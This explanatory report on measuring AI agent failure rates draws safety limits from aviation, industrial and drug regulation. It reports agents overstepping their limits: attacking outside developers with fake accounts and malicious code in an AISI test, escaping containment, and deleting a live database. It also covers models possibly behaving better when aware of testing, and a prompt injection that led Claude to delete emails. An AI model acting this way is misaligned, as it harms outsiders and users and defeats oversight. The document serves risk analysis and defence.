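AISI had left internet access on so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this had not seemed necessary with earlier models. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise within the rules. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, since agents in other runs behaved the same way with correct instructions.

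The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused it. Another member of the public, also suspicious, opened the code only in an isolated environment. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour, but the behaviour had started three days earlier. AISI found no resulting real-world harm but acknowledged that several attempts had failed narrowly, and only because people were careful.

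One agent left public messages inviting others to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. Failures can therefore become correlated when agents influence one another, as well as through the shared models and servers discussed earlier.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) agrees on the main facts. Newer models attacked less often when researchers repeated the scenario, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations disagree on whether this was because of better training or because the models were more aware of being tested. The second explanation would be much less reassuring, because such models might behave worse in real use.

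Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it targeted were part of the simulation, but Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that its reasons for thinking so were invalid. In their simulated repetitions, it also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

AISI later tested GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, before its release in similar exercises in which another language model simulated everything the agent could reach. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) reports that the model made such attacks more often than two of its predecessors. No outsider was at risk because none of the model's actions left the simulation. AISI (2026) concludes that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

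### What made the failures cheap or costly

Laid side by side, the five incidents differ most in whether anybody could undo the damage and in who was in the way.

| Incident | Could anyone undo it? | Check before the action took effect | Who was at risk | How far the fault could spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Yes, from backups | None | One business and the people in its records | Other apps with a single shared database |
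| Operator | At best partly, but the cost was small | The agent skipped it | The user | Any user who had provided a login |
| Cruise | No | None, and no time for one | A bystander | The whole fleet of 950 cars |
| GPT-4o | The update, but not users' decisions | Each user's own judgement | Mainly vulnerable users | Hundreds of millions of people in two days |
| AISI | Yes, for code that nobody had run | The maintainer's review | Maintainers and users of the software | Everyone who installed the software, if the code had got in |

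Permissions had the largest effect in the software cases. Lemkin's freeze and OpenAI's confirmation rule were both instructions, so they protected the user only as long as the agent followed them. Withholding a permission limits the damage even when the agent misunderstands its instructions, but it also prevents some useful work. For example, an agent without a grocery login can't buy eggs for a user who wants them.

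A human check is more flexible, and its value depends on who does the checking. Princeton CITP's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) separates augmentation, in which a person reviews the agent's work before it takes effect, from automation, in which nobody does. An agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be useful for augmentation but unacceptable for automation. The software maintainer was a particularly good check because he was an expert and had good reason to distrust a stranger's code. A ChatGPT user is a poor check on flattery because flattery makes people less likely to question an answer.

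Together, checks and backups can greatly reduce harm. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of an agent's wrong refunds, and the company recovers its money in three quarters of the remaining cases, leaving only 2.5% of the original loss. This calculation treats the two protections as independent, and they may not be. A wrong refund that looks normal to the reviewer will probably look normal to the accountants too, and then nobody will try to recover it.

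### Adding up the harm

The expected harm from one use of an agent is the sum, over all the ways it can fail, of the probability of each failure multiplied by its severity:

H = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + p₃s₃ + …

Here p₁ is the failure rate for the first kind of failure and s₁ is the average harm it does in that setting. Multiplying H by the exposure gives the expected harm across all users. Rabanser and colleagues trace this way of measuring risk to a 1981 paper by Kaplan and Garrick, who were wary of multiplying probability by harm because a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance can get the same score. They preferred to keep the whole list of scenarios with their probabilities and consequences.

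The formula shows how much the harm from a given failure rate depends on the task. Suppose three agents each do 50 million tasks a day, as in the running example, and each fails once in 100,000 tasks, or 500 times a day. The first writes meeting notes, and each failure wastes about $5 of someone's time. The second handles refunds and loses $80 per failure. The third answers questions about medication. Most of its wrong answers do no harm, but one in 100 puts someone in hospital at a cost of $20,000, and one in 10,000 kills someone. If a death counts as $10 million, the average harm per failure is $200 + $1,000 = $1,200.

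| Agent | Failures a day | Average harm per failure | Expected harm a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting notes | 500 | $5 | $2,500 |
| Refunds | 500 | $80 | $40,000 |
| Medication advice | 500 | $1,200 | $600,000, including five people in hospital a day and a death every 20 days |

All these severities are invented, and some people will object to assigning a value to a death. The ranking doesn't depend on that value. Even if it were zero, the medication agent would do 40 times as much harm as the note-writing agent at the same failure rate.

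The setting can change these figures as much as the task does. If a pharmacist reviewed every answer about medication and caught 95% of the errors, the third agent's expected harm would fall to $30,000 a day, less than the refund agent's. If the third agent's users were mostly elderly people taking many drugs at once, the harm per failure could easily be several times higher.

### When a few failures do most of the harm

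A general-purpose agent does all these kinds of work, and its developer may publish a single failure rate that covers them all. Suppose 90% of its tasks are meeting notes, 9% are refunds and 1% are questions about medication, and it fails at the same rate on each. If it fails 500 times a day, 450 failures involve notes and cause $2,250 of harm, 45 involve refunds and cause $3,600, and five involve medication and cause $6,000, about half the total harm.

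Halving the failure rate for meeting notes would eliminate 45% of all failures but only about 9% of the harm, so the overall failure rate alone would overstate the improvement. If medication failures doubled at the same time, the overall rate would still fall by 44%, but the expected harm would rise by about 41%.

Weighting failures by severity doesn't solve this problem if the sample is too small to include the worst ones. In the example, deaths follow one medication failure in 10,000 but account for five sixths of the harm from such failures. A developer who investigated 1,000 medication failures would have about a 90% chance of finding no deaths. The average harm in that sample would be around $200 per failure, a sixth of the true figure of $1,200. If the sample included one death, the average would be around $10,200, more than eight times too high.

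Collecting more failures is slow. With five medication failures a day, the developer would need 200 days to collect 1,000, and would wait five and a half years on average for the first death. Until then, most of the agent's failures would appear to do little harm.

For this reason, a developer can't estimate severity from past harm alone. The Replit case did little harm in the end, but anyone who knew the agent could delete a live database could have worked out the possible loss beforehand. Incident reports are valuable partly because they draw attention to such possibilities, even when no harm resulted.

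### Missing denominators and missing incidents

Incident reports rarely record how many chances an agent had to fail, which is needed to calculate a failure rate. For example, nobody outside Replit knows how many people had told its agent not to change anything, or how often it obeyed.

Cruise was a partial exception. It estimated in its recall notice that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week, as Waymo's did in March 2026, would have such a crash every 2.5 to 25 weeks. The range is wide because Cruise had seen only one such crash.

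Even when a failure rate can be calculated, it may be hard to choose the right denominator. After OpenAI reported that its agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during a test, Anthropic searched its own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, or one in 47,000. A fourth turned up in August, in transcripts that this search had missed. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents but no others as serious, a rate of one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mainly because some 98% of the added transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the model could hardly have attacked anyone in them. In AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 acted against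 outsiders in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five, but none of these rates describes ordinary use.

The fourth incident happened in January 2026, so it had gone unnoticed for about seven months. AISI also reviewed its old tests, and had scanned around 40,000 transcripts when iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Both organisations keep complete records and have specialists to read them. Most companies that use agents have neither, and presumably miss more incidents.

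Other incidents are known to the company but not to the public. Fortune (2026) reports that a group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site earlier that year, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Disclosure can also be partial. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and John Schulman, a co-founder, both asked the company for more detail about the Hugging Face attack (Fortune, 2026). Schulman wanted to know whether the main agent had been aware of what its subordinate agents were doing. The answer makes a large difference to what other developers should fix.

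Failures that become public also tend to have unusual victims. Lemkin had a large online audience, and Fowler wrote for a national newspaper. Without Fowler's column, an unwanted carton of eggs would probably have led only to a customer service complaint. The known cases therefore overrepresent failures that make a good story, and a developer who treated them as a representative sample would misjudge both how often failures happen and how severe they are.

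The databases that collect such stories can add errors. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry with an AI-generated summary, states that the deletion caused permanent data loss, although Lemkin recovered the data. Anyone who calculated average severity from such entries would count a recovered database as destroyed. Incidents that look alike can also have different causes. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, complained in Scientific American that people had lumped the 2026 test incidents together. OpenAI's agents had found a way out of their containment, Anthropic and Meta had connected models to the internet by accident, and AISI had done so on purpose. In his view, nobody was monitoring the tests in any of these cases.

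The Princeton researchers recommend a reporting system modelled on the one in American aviation, which lets pilots and others report mistakes anonymously in a standard form. This would probably bring in many more near misses, including cases like the maintainer's refusal that do no harm and reveal a great deal. But the reports would not measure how often agents are used, so a rise in reports could mean that agents had become worse, that more people were using them, or that people had become more willing to report. Only the developers have the usage figures needed to tell these apart.

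## Safety standards: how aviation, industrial control and medicine set limits

Even if a developer knows how often its agent fails, how many people use it and how much harm a failure does, it still has to decide how much risk to accept. Regulators of aircraft, industrial plants and medicines made this decision long ago, and some set numerical limits.

### One catastrophe in a billion flight hours

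An aircraft manufacturer sorts the possible failures of an aircraft's systems by how much harm they could do, and each class has its own limit. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the American aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, covers airliners:

| Class | Typical effect | Highest rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
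| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The last figure goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one in a million flight hours and estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They reasoned that a new aircraft should do no worse, so all its system faults together should cause at most one severe accident in ten million hours. Checking that total would have required a numerical analysis of every system on the aircraft. The regulators instead assumed that about 100 different failures could each be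 catastrophic, and gave each an equal share of the total:

1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

*System Design and Analysis*, the JAA's older European counterpart to the American guidance, calls the figure of 100 arbitrary. The limit therefore rests on a past accident record and two rough estimates, not on a view of how many deaths are acceptable. An aircraft with 300 possible catastrophic failures, each exactly at the limit, would have three times the intended risk. The FAA has kept the limit because aircraft designed under it have been acceptably safe in service, but it stresses that the limit is not a goal for the accident rate.

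In words, the limit is that a catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable", meaning that it is "not anticipated to occur during the total operational life of all airplanes" of one type. A type that sells well must have a lower failure rate to meet this definition, because its fleet flies more hours, but the numerical limit is the same for every type. If airlines fly 1,000 aircraft of one type for 60,000 hours each, a failure exactly at the numerical limit has a 6% chance of ever happening. With 5,000 aircraft, the chance is 26%, and if all 100 failures were at the limit, there would be about 30 catastrophic accidents over the life of the type. The FAA does not accept a calculated rate of one in a billion as sufficient if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

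Testing cannot establish such a rate, as Butler and Finelli showed, so manufacturers rely on the design. With narrow exceptions, the rules forbid any design in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is. A disaster then requires at least two failures, each likely enough to measure, and engineers can multiply their probabilities. For example, if a part fails once in a million hours and its backup has an unnoticed fault a thousandth of the time, the aircraft loses both about once in a billion hours. This calculation assumes that the failures are independent, so the FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent.

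The calculation leaves out two large sources of accidents. One is software. The JAA did not apply its numerical method directly to software because nobody can tell how many errors remain in a program, or what kind they are. Developers of flight software instead follow a prescribed process, which is stricter for software whose failure would do more harm.

The other is human error. The FAA considers it infeasible to put a probability on pilots' mistakes. If a warning is easy to recognise and the response doesn't overload the crew, the manufacturer may assume that the crew will respond correctly. Yet according to *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, from the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, analyses have found crew performance and error to be significant factors in most airliner accidents. In 2006, the NTSB, which investigates American transport accidents, expressed concern about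 safety assessments that omitted failures in the interaction between people and systems. It also wanted risk assessment to continue throughout an aircraft's life.

### Safety levels in industrial plants

IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, applies to individual safety functions rather than whole machines. In an example from an overview by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022), a valve has to open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar. Each function gets one of four safety integrity levels, depending on how reliable it has to be.

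The standard sets separate limits for functions that a plant needs occasionally and those it needs often or continuously. Pepperl+Fuchs, a manufacturer of industrial sensors, gives one use a year as the dividing line.

| Level | Occasional use: chance of failing when needed | Frequent or continuous use: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
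| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

The two scales agree for a function that is needed about once a year. If such a function fails one time in ten, it fails about once in ten years, or once in 88,000 hours, which is close to the upper limit for level 1 on the hourly scale.

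To choose a level, engineers compare the risk without the safety function to the risk they are willing to tolerate, which must first be decided. In another example from the IEC, an accident would kill one person about every ten years without protection. Reducing that risk by a factor of 80, to one death about every 800 years, requires a level 1 safety function. If that is still too frequent, the plant needs a higher level or some other protection.

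In the 1970s, designers worried mainly about parts that wear out or break at random. According to the IEC, the safety levels were introduced because systematic failures, such as errors in software or in the specification, had become more important. A British study of 34 incidents with control systems traced 44% of them mainly to the specification, 15% to design and implementation, and 6% to installation. About two thirds of the incidents therefore came mainly from faults introduced before the systems entered service, and another 20% came from changes made afterwards. More durable parts would have done little to prevent most of these incidents, and they would do little for AI agents, whose failures come mostly from how they were trained and set up.

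The levels would probably suit a simple guard around an agent better than the agent itself. For instance, engineers can specify and test a program that blocks all deletions from a live database, because it has one clear job. But they would have to choose the right column of the table. Suppose the agent in the running example, which handles 50 million tasks a day, attempts a forbidden deletion once in 100,000 tasks, and the guard misses one attempt in 500. This guard would reach level 2 in the column for occasional use. It would be excellent protection for a single user, whose agent makes such an attempt about once in 55 years. Across all users, the guard would face 500 attempts a day and let about one through.

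### Reactions that drug trials miss

Medicine has no general limit like aviation's. Regulators weigh a drug's harms against its benefits, so they may accept a dangerous side effect in a cancer drug that they would not accept in a headache pill. They also approve drugs knowing that the trials may have missed rare reactions.

Drug trials before approval often include only a few thousand people. Suppose 3,000 people in trials take a new drug that causes liver failure in one in 10,000. The chance that the trials include at least one case is 26%, and doctors might put a single case down to coincidence. By the rule of three, a 95% chance of seeing at least one case would require 30,000 people. If a million people take the drug after approval, about 100 will suffer liver failure.

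Doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected reactions after a drug goes on sale. Like reports of AI incidents, these are incomplete and don't include the number of users, so researchers also use prescription and medical records to estimate rates. Reports work best for harms that are otherwise very rare, such as sudden liver failure in healthy people, because even a few cases attract attention. But if a drug raised the yearly risk of a heart attack from 1% to 1.01%, a million users would have 100 extra heart attacks a year among 10,000 others, and doctors would have no reason to suspect the drug in any single case.

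The painkiller bromfenac went on sale in the United States in 1997 as Duract and was meant to be taken for at most ten days. Its trials had revealed no serious liver injuries. The manufacturer withdrew it in June 1998, after reports of severe liver failure that led to four deaths and eight transplants. All but one of these patients had taken the drug for longer than ten days. A stronger warning four months before the withdrawal had not solved the problem. Monitoring exposed the danger within a year, but people in pain sometimes keep taking a pill that helps, and a trial that enforces the time limit can't show what happens when they do.

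### Fifty deaths at once

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, has separate limits for the risk to one person and the risk of a disaster. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* sets the highest tolerable risk of death at one in 1,000 a year for workers and one in 10,000 a year for members of the public exposed to a risk that others impose on them. The highest tolerable frequency for an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people is once in 5,000 years.

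A limit on each person's risk does not restrict the total number of deaths. If an agent had ten million users and exposed each to a one-in-10,000 risk of death a year, it would kill about 1,000 people a year without exceeding the limit for the public. The HSE notes that a low average risk to individuals can still add up to a total that society won't accept.

The criterion for 50 deaths came from a political judgement. After studies of the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, and some improvements there, ministers decided that the remaining risk was just tolerable. The HSE then used that level of risk as a guide for other sites. It cautions that the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit other disasters, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

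An accident that kills fifty people once every 5,000 years causes an average of one death a century. *Catastrophe aversion* (Treich and Rheinberger, 2016) examines how society should compare one major accident with many small ones that kill the same number of people in total. One reason to consider the major accident worse is that it can do further damage, for example by overwhelming local hospitals. The HSE adds that such an accident can destroy trust in the institutions meant to protect people, even if their precautions were very good. People are also less willing to accept hazards that are hard to judge, or that mainly affect children or people who benefit little from them.

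On the other hand, each victim loses just as much in a small accident. A regulator that counted every death in a disaster as three would prevent one such death rather than two deaths in separate accidents, so more people would die in total. The public may not want this weighting either. Covey, Robinson and colleagues (2010), in *Responsibility, scale and the valuation of rail safety*, surveyed people about rail accidents and found that they did not value preventing a death significantly more if it was one of many in the same accident. They cared more about who was responsible, and gave priority to preventing deaths caused by a failure of the railway over deaths caused by an adult victim's own irresponsible behaviour.

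Guidance from HSE, the British regulator, reflects both views. Its *COMAH Safety Reports*, on sites with major accident hazards, quotes advice that decisions about safety spending should take account of large numbers of people dying at once. In its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, HSE noted that research had questioned giving large accidents extra mathematical weight, and it preferred to use the expected number of deaths. I think the further damage disasters cause is a good reason to worry more about them, but a regulator can count that damage separately instead of inflating the number of deaths.

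In Britain, companies must stay within the limits and also reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). They can refuse a further safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The HSE guidance put the value of preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008. It mentioned a suggestion that companies whose risks are near the limit should pay up to ten times the benefit, or about £16.5 million per death prevented.

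With AI agents, it may be unclear what counts as one accident. A faulty update that made an agent give dangerous medical advice could kill 50 people in 50 towns over a month. The deaths would have a single cause, as in an explosion, but each hospital would see only one. Public trust would suffer once somebody found the connection, and by then the agent might have harmed many more people.

### What AI developers can borrow

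Severity classes would be useful for agents even without reliable failure rates. Early in aircraft design, engineers ask what would happen if each function stopped working or went wrong. The FAA wants them to do this without a detailed analysis of how the system works. A developer can do the same with a list of an agent's tools and permissions, because the severity of deleting a live database, for example, doesn't depend on which language model the agent uses.

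Aviation's severity classes also cover a far wider range than the severity score of Rabanser and colleagues, who drew partly on aviation for their measures. Aviation requires catastrophic failures to be a million times rarer than minor ones, while the weights in that score differ only by a factor of four.

If a failure can happen only during one phase of flight, such as landing, the FAA wants its probability to stay within the limit during that phase, so the manufacturer can't make the risk look smaller by averaging it over the whole flight. A developer could likewise apply the limit for medication errors to medication questions alone, even if these are only 1% of an agent's tasks.

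The numbers are much harder to transfer. If the agent in the running example had one catastrophic failure per billion tasks, it would have about 18 a year, because its users give it more than 18 billion tasks a year. The aviation definition would require that no such failure be expected during the agent's whole life. A developer who borrowed only the number would leave out the part of the standard that accounts for how much the system is used.

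Aviation's calculation also depends on a list of possible failures. Even with an arbitrary figure of 100, it works only if engineers can find most of the catastrophic ones. Pan and colleagues think established reliability methods are still a usable foundation for AI, but they point out that the field has no agreed definition of failure. Engineers cannot assign a severity class or a share of the total risk to a failure that nobody has imagined. Language models are also software, and aviation regulators did not apply the numerical method even to software written entirely by people.

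A checker built on the same model as the agent may be a poor backup. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents that shared a model often failed together. Unless the developer could show that the agent and checker fail independently, they would count as a single point of failure under the FAA's rule and could not be the only protection against a catastrophe. A permission system that runs on ordinary software would be a better candidate for a backup, though it could fail along with the agent if both relied on the same wrong information about which files were important.

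Aviation regulators can assume a good deal about pilots, who are trained, follow written procedures and practise emergencies. An agent's users may be untrained, distracted, in distress or away from the keyboard. If pilots' errors are too hard to quantify, the errors of ten million such users probably are too. A developer who assumes that users will notice a warning and respond correctly leaves out many of the edge cases that matter most.

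Aircraft also change more slowly than language models. When a manufacturer modifies an approved aircraft, the FAA sometimes requires only a simple statement that the existing safety assessment still applies. That is reasonable if the change affects one well-understood part. But retraining a language model can change its behaviour on almost any task, so much of the earlier evidence may no longer apply.

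Some of the older standards address cases where nobody can estimate a probability. The FAA doesn't set failure rates for certain evacuation equipment, such as emergency lighting, because evacuations differ too much from one another, so it accepts specific design features or reliability demonstrations instead. The HSE may look only at the possible consequences when the likelihood is very uncertain. For an agent, this could mean a rule that it must never have permission to delete both a company's records and the backups. A developer can check that rule before release without knowing how often the agent will misunderstand its instructions.

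## Robustness targets for AI agents before release

A robustness target is the highest failure rate, for a given severity, that a developer accepts before release. Suppose the developer in the running example decides that its agent may cause at most one severe failure a year, such as the permanent loss of a customer's records. Its ten million users give the agent 18.25 billion tasks a year, so the target is at most one such failure per 18.25 billion tasks.

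By the rule of three, showing such a low rate takes about 55 billion test tasks without a failure, as many as all ten million users give the agent in three years. At ten cents a task, the test would cost $5.5 billion. A product with fewer users would need a smaller test, but it would still equal three years of full use. With 1,000 users, the agent would do 1.8 million tasks a year and need 5.5 million test tasks without a failure.

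The target is much easier to meet if most tasks can't do severe harm. Suppose only one task in 1,000 can do anything irreversible, and a person checks each of these and stops 99% of the agent's errors, whatever their cause. That leaves 18.25 million dangerous tasks a year. The agent can make 100 errors a year on these tasks, or about 5.5 per million, because only about one of the 100 would get past the check. Showing that its error rate is this low takes about 550,000 dangerous test tasks without an error and costs $55,000.

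Together, the two assumptions raise the permitted rate 100,000-fold, and both could easily be wrong. In Anthropic's data on its customers' agents, up to 0.8% of tool calls looked impossible to undo. If 0.8% of tasks were dangerous instead of 0.1%, an agent that just met the easier target would cause eight severe failures a year instead of one. Most irreversible actions, such as sending a routine email, do little harm, but the developer has to decide in advance which ones to count as dangerous.

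The human check is at least as uncertain. Suppose one error in ten looks so ordinary that the reviewer always approves it. The reviewer would then miss about 11% of errors instead of 1%, and there would be 11 severe failures a year. If both assumptions are wrong in these ways, there would be 87 a year. A developer could test the reviewers by planting errors. They would have to catch 300 out of 300 to show that they miss at most 1%. But reviewers who know that errors are being planted may be more alert than those who see a real error once in 182,500 tasks.

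The easier target is at least close to what developers can measure. OpenAI says its deployment simulations can detect failures as rare as about one in 200,000 messages, though a developer would have to apply the method to dangerous tasks alone. The original target requires a failure rate about 90,000 times lower than that.

All of this assumes a limit of one severe failure a year. People disagree about how to choose that number and whether a developer should start from a number of failures at all.

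### Matching a competent person

One view is that an agent should fail no more often per task than a competent person doing the same work, however many people use it. Wider use leads to more failures, but it also brings more benefits, including preventing more human mistakes. Suppose an agent does 50 million tasks a day and makes some severe mistake once in a million tasks, while competent office workers would make it once in 500,000. The agent would make 18,250 such mistakes a year, compared with 36,500 if people did the same tasks. If the developer held the agent back until it could meet a limit of one failure a year, each year of delay would result in 18,250 additional severe mistakes.

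*The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report by Kalra and Groves, compares allowing driverless cars on sale when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are nearly perfect. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the report's 500 scenarios. In one, cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020 and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In the other, regulators wait until 2040 for nearly perfect cars, which save 580,000. Early introduction saved more lives in the long term in every scenario, and in the short term in most of them.

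The result depends heavily on how long the wait is and how the cars improve. In the early scenario, the cars are about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035, five years before the late scenario's cars go on sale. Kalra and Groves assume that cars improve faster when they drive more, so the strict policy also slows their improvement. A software agent can practise on millions of simulated tasks without any users, so a stricter target might delay it by months instead of 20 years. Waiting would then do much less harm, unless only real users can reveal the agent's remaining faults.

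A human standard is also practical because a developer can often test for it. In the office example, 1.5 million tasks without a failure would be enough, and running them would cost $150,000. An agent twice as reliable as a person would have a 22% chance of passing, so the developer would probably need a larger test that allows for a few failures. The standard also depends on which people the agent is compared with. In Waymo's comparison, human drivers in San Francisco had more than three times as many injury crashes per mile as those in Phoenix, so a standard based on one city could be far too strict or too lenient in the other.

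The main weakness of this view is that people's mistakes are mostly separate, whereas an agent can make the same mistake for everyone at once. Ten million office workers will never all delete their employers' records on the same day, but a fault shared by every copy of an agent could cause that many deletions in a day, even if the agent's average failure rate were lower than the workers'. A defender of the human standard can reply that it could stay as it is for separate failures, with an added limit on how many users a single fault can reach. One way to limit this is to send each update to a small share of users first.

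Public reactions may also differ from what the arithmetic suggests. Kalra told RAND that a backlash after even a relatively safe car crashed could halt the industry, and that the best policy probably lies between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". Six years later, a single crash halted Cruise's driverless service.

### Capping the number of failures

A developer or regulator could instead fix the number of severe failures a year and reduce the permitted rate as the product grows. With five tasks per user per day, a cap of one failure a year gives these targets:

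| Users | Tasks in a year | Highest permitted failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.8 million | 1 in 1.8 million |
| 10 million | 18 billion | 1 in 18 billion |
| 1.2 billion | 2.2 trillion | 1 in 2.2 trillion |

The last row has as many users as ChatGPT had each week in 2026.

Some harms matter mainly as totals. Hospitals have to treat everyone who is hurt, however many others used the product safely, and bystanders gain nothing from the product's popularity. A company with more users can also usually afford more safety work. Aviation partly judges risk by totals, because it accepts the possibility of a catastrophic failure only if nobody expects that failure to happen during the whole life of an aircraft type.

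The cap's weakness is that it depends on how the market is divided. Suppose two firms with five million users each replace the one with ten million, and each may cause one severe failure a year. Each firm's permitted failure rate is then twice as high, and the public can expect two failures a year instead of one. With 1,000 firms of 10,000 users each, it can expect 1,000. The cap would also favour a small, careless firm over a large, careful one. Aviation's definition has the same weakness because it applies to each type of aircraft separately.

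A regulator could avoid this by setting one cap for the whole market and dividing it in proportion to use. If the market is allowed C failures a year in N uses, a firm with n uses is allowed Cn/N failures, or C/N per use. This rate is the same for every firm, so splitting a firm makes no difference. The cap then becomes a limit on failures per use, much like the human standard, except that it gets stricter as total use grows. A firm would have to improve its product when its competitors gained users. The regulator would also need usage figures for every product, which companies rarely publish.

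Reducing the failure rate as fast as the number of users grows could be very hard. When the number of Codex users grew more than fivefold in six months, the failure rate would have had to fall by at least 80% to keep the number of failures constant, much faster than the industry-wide improvement that Trout and colleagues estimated. A strict cap would therefore force many successful products to stop accepting new users. Defenders of the cap might consider this reasonable for deadly failures, but hardly for lost documents.

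### Limiting severity first

Both of those approaches need a failure rate, which a developer often can't measure. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* proposes a third approach, in which the strength of the safeguards depends on how much is at stake, whether anyone can reverse the action, and what the agent's design enables it to do.

Partnership on AI classes summarising a document as a low-stakes task, and handling sensitive data or altering critical code as high-stakes. It counts payments, deletions and sent messages as irreversible. An agent that chooses its own tools and remembers earlier sessions needs closer monitoring than one that follows a fixed procedure, because its mistakes can compound in ways that are hard to notice. Partnership on AI recommends several layers of automatic checks, before an action, during it and across a series of steps,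 since no single check will catch everything.

Limiting an agent's permissions also works for edge cases nobody has imagined, since an agent can't misuse a permission it doesn't have. According to Princeton CITP, being able to undo an agent's actions is especially important when no person reviews them first.

However, people often want an agent to take actions that nobody can undo. If the agent asks for confirmation every time, users may stop reading the requests. In the running example, an agent that asks about only one task in 1,000 would interrupt each user about twice a year, and most people would probably pay attention. If it asked about one task in five, it would interrupt them every day, and the check would be much less likely to stop 99% of errors. Partnership on AI adds that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that badly adjusted monitoring can overwhelm the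 people who receive the warnings.

Developers can answer much of this objection by making more actions reversible. An email program can hold outgoing messages for ten minutes, and a file system can keep deleted files for a month. A spending limit of $50 would let an agent buy eggs but not a flight. None of these measures requires the user to approve anything, although somebody still has to notice the mistake in time. They do little when an agent's output is advice, as with the faulty update to GPT-4o.

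Commercial pressure tends to loosen such limits. When Anthropic first tested Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets its model use a person's web browser, users approved each website, and the agent normally asked before it published, bought or shared anything sensitive. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, the extension can now act without the user approving every step. A separate program, called a classifier, compares each action with the user's request and blocks those that don't match. Users can switch back to approving actions themselves. Fatigue can make users check less carefully and doesn't affect the classifier, but the developer has to show that the classifier doesn't miss the same problems as the agent.

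### Releasing in stages

A developer can also release the agent to a few users first, fix the failures that appear, and then add more users. Suppose the number of users grows tenfold each month, from 1,000 to ten million. A failure that happens once in a million tasks has a 14% chance of appearing in the first month and a 78% chance in the second, when the agent has 10,000 users. If the developer then stops adding users and takes ten days to fix the fault, it will cause an average of 0.5 more failures in that time, compared with about 500 after an immediate release to ten million users.

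Anthropic released its browser extension this way. The company's main worry was prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a website or email to trick an agent into acting against its user. In one early test, a fake message about "mailbox hygiene" led Claude to delete a user's emails without asking. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* argues that internal tests can't reproduce the full variety of people's requests, the websites they visit and the forms malicious content takes in practice.

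| Stage | Who could use the extension | Attacks that succeeded with safeguards on | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1,000 subscribers to the Max plan | 11.2% (23.6% without the new safeguards) | 123 cases in 29 scenarios |
| November 2025 | All Max subscribers | 1.4% with Claude Opus 4.5 | An automatic attacker with 100 attempts per environment |
| 2026 | All paying subscribers | None with Claude Opus 5, 0.3% with Claude Fable 5 | Stronger attacks from professional testers |

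The table shows that the extension became available to more people as its defences improved, though the tests differ too much to measure that improvement precisely.

Some critics thought even the first stage came too early. Willison (2025) called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate" and had trouble imagining when releasing such an agent would be a good idea. The figure is the success rate of attacks on the agent's autonomous mode, which Anthropic didn't recommend. How often users suffer harm also depends on how often they meet an attack. If one task in 10,000 contained an attack, 1,000 users with five tasks a day would suffer a successful one about every 18 days, and ten million users would suffer 560 a day. On these invented figures, a small pilot looks defensible, but a general release at the same success rate does not.

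A more basic objection is that a developer can learn from a failure only after someone has suffered it. This may be acceptable when the failure is a lost draft, particularly if the user volunteered, but not when it is a death. The rarest failures are also very unlikely to appear in the early stages. In the example with tenfold growth, the first four months include about 167 million tasks, so a failure that happens once in 18 billion tasks has less than a 1% chance of appearing before the agent reaches ten million users.

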